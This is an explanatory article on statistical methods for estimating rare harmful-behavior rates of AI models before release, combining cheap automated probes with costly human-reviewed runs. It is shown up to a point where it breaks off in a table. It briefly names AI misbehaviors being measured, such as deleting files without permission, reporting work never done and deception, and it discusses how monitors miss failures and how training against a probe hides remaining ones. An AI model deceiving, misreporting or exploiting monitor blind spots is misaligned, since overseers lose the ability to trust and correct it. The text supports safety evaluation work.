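# Combining cheap and expensive evaluations to estimate rare failure rates of AI models

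## Rare failures and the cost of counting them

Before releasing an AI model, its developer wants to know how often the model will do something harmful, such as deleting files it had no permission to touch or reporting work it never did. Most such behaviors are rare in a well-trained model, which makes their failure rates hard to measure. The failure rate is the probability that a given model shows a defined harmful behavior on a task drawn from a defined population. The most trustworthy way to estimate it is to let the model work in a realistic software environment and have people review what it did, which can cost tens of dollars a run. Automated tests cost cents but make mistakes. A family of statistical methods combines the two, using a few expensive runs to correct the estimate from many cheap ones.

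Small failure rates matter because so many people now use these models. OpenAI has more than a billion active users across its products, CTV News reported in 2026. Its coding agent Codex had over 5 million weekly users by June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). If each of those users gave Codex one task a week, and it did something harmful on 1 task in 1,000, there would be 5,000 harmful runs every week. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do a similar calculation for a much rarer failure. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, a million queries a day will produce one a day on average. The chance of at least one on any particular day is about 63%. So behavior that testers will almost never see can still occur fairly regularly in public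 use, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*.

### What the rate refers to

A model's failure rate is defined only once the evaluator has fixed the population of tasks, the version of the model, the setting in which it runs and what counts as a failure.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI show how much work this takes in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They wanted to forecast how often new models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave in ChatGPT. They sampled user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, excluding temporary chats, employee traffic, enterprise and API use, Codex sessions and anything with a file attached. The model under test wrote a new reply to each conversation in an environment built to resemble production. For each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, they fixed an automated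 grader's instructions so that "failure" would mean the same thing before and after release. They then stated their forecasts as rates per 100,000 turns.

The estimate depends on each of these choices. When the group replaced recent traffic with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 instead of 1.75. For the typical category, the misbehavior rate also varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and its successor, possibly because OpenAI was adjusting system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) during deployment.

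The failure rate also depends on whether the unit is a turn or a conversation. If each conversation has 20 turns and the turns fail independently, a rate of 10 per 100,000 turns becomes roughly 200 per 100,000 conversations. In practice, the turns probably don't fail independently.

### Randomness over tasks and over outputs

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same task can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A "failure probability" can therefore average over the tasks, the model's random choices, or both, and researchers do not always mean the same average. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study models that always choose the most likely next word, so all the randomness lies in the inputs. Angell and colleagues hold one query fixed and ask how often the model answers it harmfully.

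Write p(x) for the chance that the model fails on task x. The overall failure rate p is the average of p(x) over the population of tasks. Score a run 1 if the model fails and 0 if it does not. The variance of that score, meaning its average squared distance from its own mean, then splits in two:

p(1 − p) = Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]

The first term on the right comes from differences between tasks and the second from the model's own randomness on a given task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise. Running each task several times shrinks only the prediction noise. With m tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the estimated rate is

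(1/m) × { Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] / K }

Suppose the overall failure rate p is 1 in 1,000. Every task might carry the same 1-in-1,000 chance of failure, or the model might always fail on 1 task in 1,000 and never on the rest. An evaluator who runs each task once cannot tell these cases apart. If the evaluator instead runs each of 200 tasks ten times, the results are as informative about p as running 2,000 different tasks in the first case. In the second case, the nine extra runs of each task add no information.

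Wang measured both kinds of noise in comparisons between pairs of models on standard capability benchmarks and found that prediction noise is usually larger, so repeats help considerably there. This may not hold for rare harms. *Forecasting Rare LLM Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) found that risk is often concentrated in the few queries most likely to elicit the bad behavior. However, some prompts look safe on one try and produce a harmful answer only after thousands of tries. For a fixed number of runs, fresh tasks are never worse than repeats for estimating p, but evaluators may be tempted to reuse a realistic sandbox that took a week to build.

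### Counting directly

The obvious way to estimate a failure rate is to run the model on n independently drawn tasks, count k failures and report k/n. Engineers use the same method to estimate how often a structure or a machine will fail. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) explain in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* that a probability of failure is the average of a yes-or-no score, and that the total computation is the computation for one evaluation times the number of evaluations.

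How many does it take? Each score has variance p(1 − p), so the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of that. What matters for a rare event is the error relative to the rate itself, since being off by 0.1 percentage points is trivial if the rate is 20% and ruinous if it is 0.1%. Dividing by p gives

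relative standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The approximation holds when p is small. Since np is the expected number of failures, precision depends on how many failures are expected rather than on the number of runs. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes 100,000 runs if the model fails once in 1,000 runs and 10 million if it fails once in 100,000.

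In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has $100,000 to estimate a model's failure rate. The true rate, which the evaluator does not know, is 1 in 1,000 tasks. Each expensive run, the most trusted measurement available, costs $50.

A budget of $100,000 buys 2,000 expensive runs, with 2 expected failures and a relative standard error of 1/√2, or about 71%. The evaluator will see no failures 14% of the time and report a rate of zero. They will see exactly one failure 27% of the time, and four or more another 14% of the time, which makes the reported rate at least twice the true one. Comparisons between models are even less reliable. If the developer retrains the model and halves its failure rate, and the evaluator spends another $100,000 testing the new version, the improved model will still fail at least as many times as the old one in about 39% of such comparisons. Reducing the relative standard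 error to 10% for a single model would cost $5 million.

Laboratories count failures directly when each run takes few resources. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's evaluation of its o1 model, in which an automated monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. That is about 170 flagged responses, enough for a relative error near 8%. The evaluation was feasible because nobody had to build a sandbox or read 100,000 transcripts.

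They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a version fine-tuned to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs of each typically produced no failures from either, so the evaluator could not tell whether the fine-tuning had any effect. Finding out took a few hundred thousand runs in total, even though one line of code can detect the failure.

OpenAI can draw on production traffic, but it runs into the same limit at lower failure rates. It analyzed about 1.3 million conversations for its deployment forecasts, and its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at behaviors that occur about once in 200,000 messages. Plain sampling cannot measure the rates that Parulekar and Liu study, which range from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion.

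### When the count is zero

The formula for the standard error breaks down when k is zero, because putting an estimate of zero into it gives an error of zero. A clean record does limit how high the rate can be, though. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Find the p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

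The last step uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. The result is known as the rule of three, which says that after n runs with no failure, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 operations with no deaths or complications.

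Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give a medical example of how weak the evidence from a small sample with no failures can be. An established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. If the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would still be about a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

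The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluations. Reichherzer and colleagues mention a test of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no instance of the behavior it was looking for in 2,800 runs, but the true rate could still be about 1 in 930. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the rule to state what a planned test can detect. With 100,000 samples, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once only if it occurs at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

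*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* points out that the 3 in the rule of three bounds the expected number of failures in the next batch of the same size. It is often misread as a limit on the actual number. At a failure rate of exactly 3/n, the next n runs would contain four or more failures about a third of the time.

A monitor can miss failures, so a count of its alerts can understate the failure rate. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding-agent runs over five months, and none triggered an alert at the highest severity. Taking 10 million as a low figure, the rule of three puts the rate of such alerts below about 1 in 3 million (if the runs were independent, which is doubtful). If the monitor misses half of the real cases, the bound on real cases is twice as high as the bound on alerts. A monitor that misses all of them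 would also have produced no alerts.

### Cheaper measurements and their errors

The evaluator cannot afford enough expensive runs, so the alternative is a cheaper measurement with lower fidelity, meaning that it matches the behavior and setting of interest less closely. A cheap probe is a low-cost measurement of the same case an expensive run would measure, and there are three main ways to get one.

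An evaluator can leave the model's behavior unchanged and use a cheaper grader, such as a program or another language model, instead of human reviewers. Williams and colleagues had a GPT-5 model label all their conversations. The risk is that the cheaper grader will mislabel some responses.

A cheaper environment changes the model's situation. For example, an evaluation might ask the model in chat what it would do instead of giving it a working computer system on which to act. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the responses of real software tools. The estimated failure rate can be wrong even if every label is correct, because the model may behave differently in the cheaper environment than in the real one.

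The evaluator can also study a related model that fails more often. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, and Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the effect of safety training. The evaluator then finds failures quickly, but needs a way to estimate the original model's failure rate from the related model's.

For a probe that flags some cases and passes others, two numbers describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the probe flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Let the hypothetical evaluator's probe cost $0.10, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. That sounds like a good probe. Spending the whole $100,000 on it buys a million probes, with these results on average:

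| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless cases | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All cases | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true failures. Here it is 800 out of 10,790, or 7.4%. More than nine flags in ten are false because harmless cases outnumber failures 999 to 1.

When events are rare, a test's precision depends far more on its false-alarm rate than on its sensitivity. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives the example of a newborn screening test for a disorder that affects 1 baby in 250,000. Raising the false-alarm rate from zero to 1 in 13,000 cuts the test's precision from 100% to 4.9%. Also lowering sensitivity from 100% to 90% reduces precision only slightly further, to 4.5%. Similarly, halving the hypothetical probe's false alarms would nearly double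 its precision to 13.8%, while catching every failure instead of 80% would raise it only to 9.1%.

If the evaluator reports the flagged share as the failure rate, the estimate is 1.08%, nearly eleven times the true rate, with a relative standard error of about 1%. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average an estimator would give over many repetitions, and variance measures how much the estimates scatter around that average. Mean squared error, the usual overall measure of accuracy, is the variance plus the square of the bias. Counting failures in 2,000 expensive runs has no bias but a large variance, while the flagged share has a large bias and a small variance. The root mean squared error of the flagged share from a million probes is about 14 times that of the failure rate estimated from the 2,000 expensive runs. More probes would not help, because they reduce only the variance.

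Engineers have long faced the same choice between an accurate simulation and a less expensive one. In aerodynamics, one program may resolve turbulence down to its smallest eddies while another computes only the average flow. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) describes the approach that resulted, which does most of the computation with cheap models but still uses the expensive one to keep the final answer accurate. Survey statisticians do something similar, called double sampling. They take a rough measurement of a large sample and a careful one of a small part of it, then use the relation between the two to correct the estimate for the whole. The cheap measurement doesn't have to be right on average in either field. Chaudhuri and Willcox note that a low-fidelity model with a systematic bias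 can still help, as long as its results rise and fall with those of the high-fidelity model. So a ten-cent probe that reads eleven times too high may still be well worth running, provided the evaluator measures how its flags correlate with failures in the expensive runs.

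## Pairing cheap and expensive runs, and measuring how well they agree

To find out how a probe's flags relate to real failures, an evaluator has to measure some cases with both the cheap probe and the expensive run. Each case measured both ways is called a paired run. Before committing most of the budget, the evaluator collects a small set of paired runs, called a pilot, to decide whether the probe is worth using.

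### Running a pilot

For testing robots, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, set out a procedure that carries over to language models fairly directly. They wanted to know how well the control program of a robot arm would handle unfamiliar objects. They fixed a rule for turning any real setup into a simulated one with a matching object, camera and starting position. Then they simulated all the setups and chose a random subset to run on a real robot as well. For a program trained only to put a tomato on a plate, real and simulated scores had an average correlation of 0.72 in samples of 60 objects. (A correlation of 1 means that one score is an exact rising straight-line function of the other, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.)

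For a language model, the steps would be:

1. Draw cases at random from the population of tasks that the failure rate refers to.
2. Write a rule for turning a real case into its cheap version, and freeze it along with the probe's version, instructions and threshold.
3. Run the cheap probe on every case.
4. Choose cases for the expensive run at random, with known probabilities.
5. Have people review the expensive runs without seeing the probe's results.

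Suppose the model gets a code repository, a working terminal and a task in the expensive run, while in the cheap version it gets a chat message that contains the task and a list of files and asks for the next command. A script should convert the expensive cases into cheap ones. If an engineer writes the cheap versions by hand, they may include hints about the expected failure, and then the agreement measured in the pilot won't carry over to the thousands of cases that a script converts later.

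The version of the probe matters because a new release of the same grader can score quite differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares the scores that an old and a new Qwen model gave to the same 258 items. Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings order pairs of items, was about 0.63, meaning that, ties aside, the two versions disagreed on the order of nearly one pair in five. Converting old scores to new ones with a formula fitted on 40 shared items reduced the errors modestly for Qwen but increased them for another grader, Gemma. If a provider retires the grader halfway through a study, it is safer to score every case again with the new version than to convert the old scores.

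The evaluator also has to tune the probe on cases that aren't in the pilot. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train a predictor and to measure its errors makes the errors look too small. The confidence intervals are then too narrow.

When the cheap version is a different environment rather than a different grader, the model runs twice, and its random choices differ between the two runs. This limits the correlation even if the cheap environment is perfect. Two independent runs of the same tasks in the same environment have a correlation of

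Var[p(x)] / (p(1 − p))

which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. If that share is a quarter, a flawless copy of the real environment has a correlation of only 0.25 with the real one. Averaging many cheap runs of each task would raise it toward 0.5, the square root of the share. Badithela and colleagues did something like this. They used the same random seed in both settings and averaged the simulated score over 20 starting positions close to each real one.

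The researchers could not fully follow their own procedure because the 120 or so real objects did not come from a larger catalog. They took the extra simulated objects from a different collection, which they filtered for similarity. Evaluators of language models can usually avoid this problem by drawing all cases from one pool of tasks.

### Getting failures into the pilot

A pilot of 200 random pairs would cost the hypothetical evaluator about $10,000, a tenth of the budget. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the pilot would contain 0.2 failures on average, and 82% of such pilots would contain none. In those pilots, the correlation would be undefined because every expensive run would have the same result.

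Engineers often manage with much smaller pilots. Stanley, Coons and colleagues (2026), in *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling*, put the feasible number at 5 to 20 pairs. They find that the correlation is the most important quantity to estimate well, and that small pilots lead engineers to split their budgets badly. If the true correlation between two normally distributed scores is 0.9, a pilot of 10 pairs will typically give an estimate between 0.62 and 0.98, even though every pair provides some information. For a rare yes-or-no failure, nearly all the pairs are harmless cases with no flag, which provide little information about the correlation.

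Sensitivity is especially hard to measure this way, because only true failures count toward it. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of random cases needed is inversely proportional to how common the failures are. To measure a sensitivity of 80% with a standard error of 10 percentage points, the evaluator needs 16 failures. Finding them takes 16,000 random expensive runs, which cost $800,000.

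Over-sampling the flagged cases avoids this problem. *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (2025) describes the general design, a form of double sampling. Researchers divide people into groups by the cheap measurement, then take the expensive measurement on a random sample from each group. Because they set the sampling probability in each group, they can weight the results to represent the whole population.

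Suppose the evaluator probes 20,000 cases for $2,000, then spends $10,000 on 200 expensive runs, half of them on flagged cases. On average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases probed | 216 | 19,784 |
| Expensive runs | 100 | 100 |
| Cases that each expensive run represents | 2.16 | 198 |
| Failures found | 7.4 | 0.02 |

The pilot now contains about seven failures instead of 0.2. To estimate the failure rate in the original population, the evaluator multiplies each failure by the number of cases it represents. The flagged group contributes 7.4 × 2.16, or 16 failures in 20,000 cases, which is a rate of 0.08%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 3.7%.

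This design measures precision reasonably well, at 7.4% with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The false-alarm rate follows from the precision and the share of cases flagged. But the design provides very little information about the failures that the probe misses. In 98% of pilots, the 100 unflagged cases will include no failure, and the evaluator will estimate sensitivity at 100% instead of the true 80%. In the other 2%, one missed failure will count as 198, and the estimated sensitivity will drop to about 7%. The estimated failure rate is right on average over many pilots, but far too high in the rare pilot that finds a missed failure.

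A probe that gives graded scores helps here, because the evaluator can take more of the unflagged cases from just below the threshold, where missed failures are more likely. But every case must keep some chance of selection, as Marchant and Rubinstein's method also requires, because reweighting can't recover a kind of failure that is never sampled.

Another option is to run the probe on known failures from past incidents or human red-teaming. Running it on fifty of them would cost $5 and give the sensitivity to within about 6 percentage points. But known failures may be more obvious than the rest, so this estimate is probably too high.

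### Agreement across models, harms and cases

When a developer reports that a cheap test "correlates with" a realistic one, the agreement may be across models, across categories, or across cases within one model. Agreement across models means that models with more flags on the cheap test also fail more on the realistic one, which a developer might find by comparing ten models. Agreement across categories means that the two tests' average results rise and fall together across deception, data deletion and other harms. Williams and colleagues' forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior allow this kind of comparison. Agreement across cases within one model means that the cheap test flags the particular tasks on which that model fails.

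Only the agreement across cases helps the evaluator estimate one model's failure rate more precisely. Take two imaginary probes that produce identical totals for three models, with all figures per 1,000 tasks:

| | Failures | Flags from either probe | Failures that probe A flags | Failures that probe B flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 1.6 |

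Across models, both probes correlate perfectly with the true failure rate. Within any one model, probe A's flags have a correlation of about 0.8 with failures, while probe B's flags fall on tasks at random, so their correlation is zero.

Suppose the evaluator gives Model 2 expensive runs on 200 random tasks and draws 6 failures instead of the expected 4. Probe A flags 2% of tasks over thousands of tasks, and it will probably flag a higher share of these 200. The excess is evidence that the sample was unlucky, so the evaluator can lower the estimate. With probe B, the number of flags is unrelated to the number of failures in the sample, so the evaluator learns nothing from it. The same is true if the rows of the table are categories of harm instead of models.

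The gap between these correlations can be large. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares automatic metrics with human ratings of machine translations. On English-to-Russian translations by 15 systems, the metric BLEURT-20 had a correlation of 0.956 with human ratings across the systems' average scores, but an average correlation of 0.372 across individual passages from the same system. Much of the difference arises because averaging over many passages cancels out the errors on single ones. The metrics with the highest correlations across systems also aren't necessarily the best for individual passages. COMET-QE came 29th out of 30 metrics across systems but 4th within them. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites earlier studies in which metrics also did better on whole systems than on single sentences.

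*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that, with plenty of cheap measurements, the share of trusted labels an evaluator can save is about the square of the correlation across cases. For BLEURT-20, that share is 14% when estimating one system's average score. Using the correlation across systems by mistake would give 91%.

An evaluator can calculate the correlation between a yes-or-no probe and the expensive runs from the probe's sensitivity, its false-alarm rate and the failure rate. When failures and flags are both rare, the squared correlation is close to sensitivity times precision. For the hypothetical ten-cent probe, that is 0.8 × 0.074, or about 6%. So if the evaluator picks cases for expensive runs at random, the probe saves only about one expensive run in 17, even though it catches four failures in five. Halving its false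 alarms would raise the saving to 11%.

### Agreement among the failures themselves

When failures are scarce, graded scores would make every pair informative, but almost all of the pairs would be ordinary cases, and the evaluator cares about the worst 1 in 1,000. Reviewers would rate how close the model came to deleting files without permission, instead of recording only whether it did. If the true correlation were 0.9, a pilot of 200 pairs would typically put it between 0.87 and 0.92.

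Suppose the cheap and expensive scores are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9. Of the cases in the top tenth on one score, about 69% are in the top tenth on the other. The overlap falls to about 44% for the top 1 in 1,000 and about 26% for the top 1 in a million.

The overlap shrinks because the gap that noise has to make up grows with the threshold, while the noise stays the same size. The expensive score equals 0.9 times the cheap score plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.44. The 1-in-1,000 threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. A case with exactly that cheap score has an expected expensive score of 2.78, so noise must add 0.31 for it to reach the threshold. At 1 in a million, the threshold is 4.75 and noise must add 0.48, which happens in fewer cases. Cases past the threshold also lie closer to it as it rises.

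Tail dependence measures how well two scores agree at the extreme high end. Take the probability that one score is above its u-th percentile given that the other is above its own; tail dependence is the limit of this probability as u approaches 100%. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the value for several distributions. For two normal scores, it is zero at any correlation below 1. For two scores with a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails, it stays positive. With a correlation of 0.9 and 4 degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails), it is 0.63.

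The difference comes from how extreme values arise. Multiplying two normal scores by the same random factor can produce a pair of Student t scores, so occasionally both are extreme. In an AI evaluation, a password left in a task's files might be such a shared factor if it raises the risk of failure equally in the cheap and realistic versions. If failures come from many small influences that differ between the two versions, the normal distribution probably fits better.

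We can't tell from the correlation alone which of these applies. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* notes that there is no general relation between linear correlation and tail dependence. For example, Student t scores have some tail dependence even when their correlation is zero.

The probe can still be useful when the tail dependence is zero. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* stresses that zero tail dependence does not imply independence in the tail. An overlap of 26% at the 1-in-a-million threshold is still 260,000 times the overlap expected by chance.

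To check for weak agreement in the tail, the evaluator can over-sample cases with high cheap scores and compute the reweighted overlap at thresholds of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and, if there are enough cases, 1 in 1,000. If the overlap keeps falling, agreement at rarer thresholds will probably be worse still. A single moderate threshold isn't enough, because the overlap there can be higher than at more extreme thresholds. *Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013) shows that even for the Student t distribution, the overlap at the 99th percentile is higher than the limit it approaches further into the tail.

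The evaluator can compensate by flagging more cases. In the normal example, flagging the top 1 in 100 on the cheap score catches about 93% of the worst 1 in 1,000 on the expensive score. Only about 9% of those flags are correct, so most of the expensive runs go to false alarms.

### When a good pilot is misleading

**The pilot used an older model.** A probe's accuracy depends partly on which model's output it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two smaller models' answers to biology questions. He measured its quality by J, the share of correct answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted. J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09, barely better than guessing, for answers by Gemma 3. In one comparison in his case study, reusing one model's calibration for both models made the better one look worse,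 with apparent confidence.

Pilots on older models may also overstate agreement on newer ones. *References Matter* (2025) finds that automatic metrics agree less with people on summaries by large language models than on a dataset of older systems' summaries. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the result fits earlier findings that agreement falls as the output improves.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose collecting a few trusted labels for each new model and testing whether the old calibration's errors still average zero. In their experiment, the calibration carried over to three other configurations but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose true scores were 0.31 lower than predicted.

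For rare failures, a few random labels won't reveal much, so the evaluator should again over-sample flagged cases. The evaluator should compare sensitivity and the false-alarm rate between the old model and the new one, rather than precision, which falls whenever the model improves. If the new model fails half as often and the probe is as good as before, precision drops from 7.4% to 3.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes the related point that a correction based on sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stays valid when only the true rate changes. The comparison can use Fiedler's J, with a confidence interval for the difference between the two models. If the interval excludes zero, the evaluator can't reuse the old pilot, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that reuse is safe, especially if it is wide.

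**The pilot pooled different subgroups.** Badithela and colleagues tested a second robot program from four starting positions, and the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.59. When they left out one position, the correlation was about −0.05, so the simulator couldn't predict which attempts from the other three would succeed. The omitted position was harder than the others in both simulation and reality, and that difference accounted for nearly all of the agreement.

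The same thing could easily happen with language models. Suppose a tenth of tasks give the model terminal access, and all its failures occur on those tasks. A probe that flagged every such task would have a sensitivity of 100% and a false-alarm rate of about 10%, but it would add no information beyond a list of which tasks include a terminal. Computing the correlation separately within each subgroup would reveal this. If the correlation disappears, the evaluator can get the same benefit without the probe by fixing the number of expensive runs in each subgroup and weighting the subgroup's failure rate by its known share of tasks.

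**The developer trained the model against the probe.** Training removes the failures that the probe flags and leaves the ones it misses. Suppose the model initially fails on 100 tasks in 100,000 and the probe flags 80 of those failures. If training eliminates 90% of the flagged failures and none of the others, 8 flagged and 20 unflagged failures remain, so the probe's sensitivity drops from 80% to 29%. The number of correct flags falls by a factor of 10, but the true failure rate falls by a factor of only 3.6.

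Landesberg and Narayan describe an extreme version, the surrogate paradox, in which a proxy score correlates with the real outcome, but a change that raises the score makes the outcome worse. In one of their examples, a grader gives long answers higher scores, so choosing a system by those scores selects for length.

To check for this, the developer needs a second probe that was not used in training, preferably one that works differently. The evaluator can then do expensive runs on cases that the training probe passed but the held-back probe flagged. If true failures that only the held-back probe flags have become more common since training, relative to those that both probes flag, the training probe has lost sensitivity. But two graders built on similar language models may miss the same failures, so some expensive runs should still go to cases that neither probe flagged.

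## Correcting a cheap average with a few expensive runs

The evaluator can use the flags in the paired runs to correct the estimate, because they help show whether the sample happened to contain too many or too few failures. The flags serve as a control variate, which is a quantity that correlates with the quantity of interest and has an average that is known or easy to estimate.

### The best correction

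Let Y be 1 if the model fails in an expensive run and 0 if it doesn't. Let F be 1 if the probe flags the case and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator makes n paired runs on randomly chosen cases and runs the probe alone on a much larger random sample from the same population. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is

estimate = Ȳ − λ × (F̄ − μ)

Here Ȳ and F̄ are the shares of failures and flags in the paired runs, μ is the share of flags in the large sample, and λ is a coefficient that the evaluator chooses. The estimate goes down when flags are more common in the paired runs than in the large sample, and up when they are less common.

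To find the best λ, suppose the large sample is big enough to make μ practically exact. The estimate is then the average of n independent terms of the form Y − λ(F − μ), and its variance is

(1/n) × { Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² Var(F) }

The covariance, Cov(Y, F), is the average product of the two scores' deviations from their means. As a function of λ, the variance is a parabola with its lowest point at

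λ* = Cov(Y, F) / Var(F)

Substituting this value gives

(1/n) × { Var(Y) − Cov(Y, F)² / Var(F) } = (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y) / n

where ρ is the correlation between failures and flags across cases. Counting failures in n expensive runs has a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the correction removes a share ρ² of it. This is the source of Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb for the share of trusted labels saved.

For a yes-or-no probe, λ* equals the failure rate among flagged cases minus the failure rate among unflagged ones. This difference is the average number of extra failures that come with each surplus flag.

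Suppose the evaluator tests a model that fails on 20% of tasks. The ten-cent probe still catches 80% of failures and flags 1% of harmless cases, so it flags 16.8% of all cases. About 95.2% of the flagged cases are failures, compared with 4.8% of the unflagged ones, so λ* is 0.904. The evaluator makes 200 paired runs and finds 46 failures, or 23%. The probe flags 39 of the same 200 cases, or 19.5%, 2.7 percentage points more than in the large sample. The corrected estimate is 23% − 0.904 × 2.7%, or 20.6%.

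The squared correlation here is 0.71, so the correction removes 71% of the variance and cuts the standard error from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5. Matching that precision by counting alone would take about 700 expensive runs instead of 200 and cost an extra $25,000.

In practice, the evaluator has a limited number of probes and doesn't know μ exactly. The share of variance removed is then ρ² times the share of probed cases that get no expensive run, according to *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025). Nine extra probes for every paired run give 90% of the full benefit, and the ten probes together cost $1, compared with $50 for the run. If every probed case also gets an expensive run, there is no benefit, because the probes provide no information about cases outside the sample.

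### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates an average from many cheap predictions plus a correction learned from a few trusted labels. For a failure rate, the evaluator starts with the flagged share in the large sample and adds the average difference between failures and flags in the paired runs:

estimate = μ + (Ȳ − F̄)

This is the control-variate formula with λ set to 1. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) instead chooses λ from the data. When cheap predictions are plentiful, the best value is the λ* derived above. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that survey statisticians already had both versions, which they called the difference estimator and the generalized regression estimator.

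Both versions are unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the probe flags cases by coin toss. The paired cases and the probe-only cases are random samples from the same population, so F̄ and μ are equal on average, and any fixed multiple of their difference averages zero. The failure share in the random expensive runs is unbiased, so correcting it by this multiple leaves it unbiased.

It would not hold if the evaluator picked paired cases because they looked suspicious, or wrote the paired cases by hand and took the probe-only cases from real traffic. F̄ and μ would then differ on average, and the correction would add a bias of its own. (A pilot that over-samples flagged cases can still contribute, but only with the right weights.)

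With λ fixed at 1, poor predictions can make an unbiased estimate very imprecise, although *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* describes them as merely failing to improve efficiency. The usual model fails on 1 task in 1,000, and the probe flags 1.079% of cases. Suppose 2,000 paired runs happen to contain 3 failures and 27 flags (1.35%). Counting the failures gives a rate of 0.15%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.15% + 1.079% − 1.35%, or about −0.12%, which is impossible for a failure rate. With the best λ for this model, 0.074, the estimate is 0.13%.

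This is a fairly ordinary sample. With λ = 1, the estimate has ten times the variance of counting, and its relative standard error is about 225%, compared with 71% for counting.

### How rarity weakens the probe

The probe removes 71% of the variance for a model that fails on 20% of tasks. For a model that fails on 0.1%, it removes only about 6%. To see why, write p for the failure rate, s for the probe's sensitivity and f for the share of all cases that it flags. The chance that a case is both a failure and flagged is ps, so the covariance is ps − pf, and

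ρ² = p²(s − f)² / { p(1 − p) × f(1 − f) }

If failures and flags are both rare, and the probe flags failures far more often than other cases, then 1 − p and 1 − f are close to 1 and s − f is close to s. That leaves

ρ² ≈ ps² / f = s × (ps / f)

The fraction ps/f is the precision, so the squared correlation is approximately sensitivity times precision.

For the rare failure, the approximation gives 5.9%, and the exact formula gives 5.8%. For the common one, it gives 0.8 × 0.952, or 76%, which is above the exact 71% because the approximation assumes that failures are rare.

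Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are the same in every row of this table. Only the model's failure rate changes:

| Failure rate | Precision | Variance with the best λ, relative to counting | Variance with λ = 1, relative to counting |
|---|---|---|---|
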